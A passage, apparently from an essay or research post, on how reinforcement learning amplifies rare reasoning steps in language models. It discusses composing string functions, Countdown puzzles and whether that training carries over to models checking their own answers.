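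p₀ × (1 − p₀) × (a − b) / P

Suppose a model writes down the intermediate result g(x) in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of the attempts that include this step and 5% of those that don't. About 9% of its successful attempts will then include the step, so rewarding success makes the step more common, and the effect builds up over many rounds. If the model never writes the step to begin with, rewarding success can't make it more common, which is why Gandhi's Llama model first needed examples of checking.

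Reinforcement learning probably amplified a step that Yuan's model already took occasionally, passing the result of one function to the next. Once the model did this regularly, it could solve long chains that it had almost never solved before, including chains it had never practised. I think "new skill" is a fair description of what the model can do, but not of where each step came from. Park's group saw something similar in Countdown, where the untrained model could write the held-out patterns but hardly ever used them for the right puzzles.

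### From toy functions to checking an answer

String functions suit these experiments because they are clearly distinct from one another and a computer can work out every right answer. In most tasks it isn't clear what the separate skills are, but there is some evidence that the results extend beyond string functions. He, Li and colleagues ran a small test in which a model had to turn requests into commands for other software. Training on requests that needed one command didn't generalize well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea by joining existing problems with checkable answers into harder ones for training.

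The gains shrink when a task needs something the model hasn't learned. He and Li's group tested their models on related problems with extra dimensions, and on stories about medical appointments and intergalactic travel, which the models had to translate into data structures. Training on combined tasks helped only modestly.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether learning to combine skills in one task carries over to another, and their result is the most encouraging for general self-correction. They took a model that knew the single steps of Countdown but had never practised combining them, and trained it only on combinations of string functions. It then solved 35% of Countdown problems that needed three steps. By analogy, a model that has learned to solve and then check mathematics problems might also check its own work on a contract, provided it already knows how to check contracts.

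This analogy calls for caution because the notation f(g(x)) specifies which functions to use and in what order. A model that has made a mistake in a contract gets no such formula, so it has to decide for itself that a check is needed and choose one. Countdown is closer to error correction because the player has to find the right combination.

Composing functions and checking an answer also differ in how the model should treat its earlier work. To compute f(g(x)), it has to build on the g(x) it has just written, whereas checking an answer requires treating what it has just written as possibly wrong. Training that rewards only building on earlier steps could make a model better at long calculations while also teaching it to treat its own text as correct.
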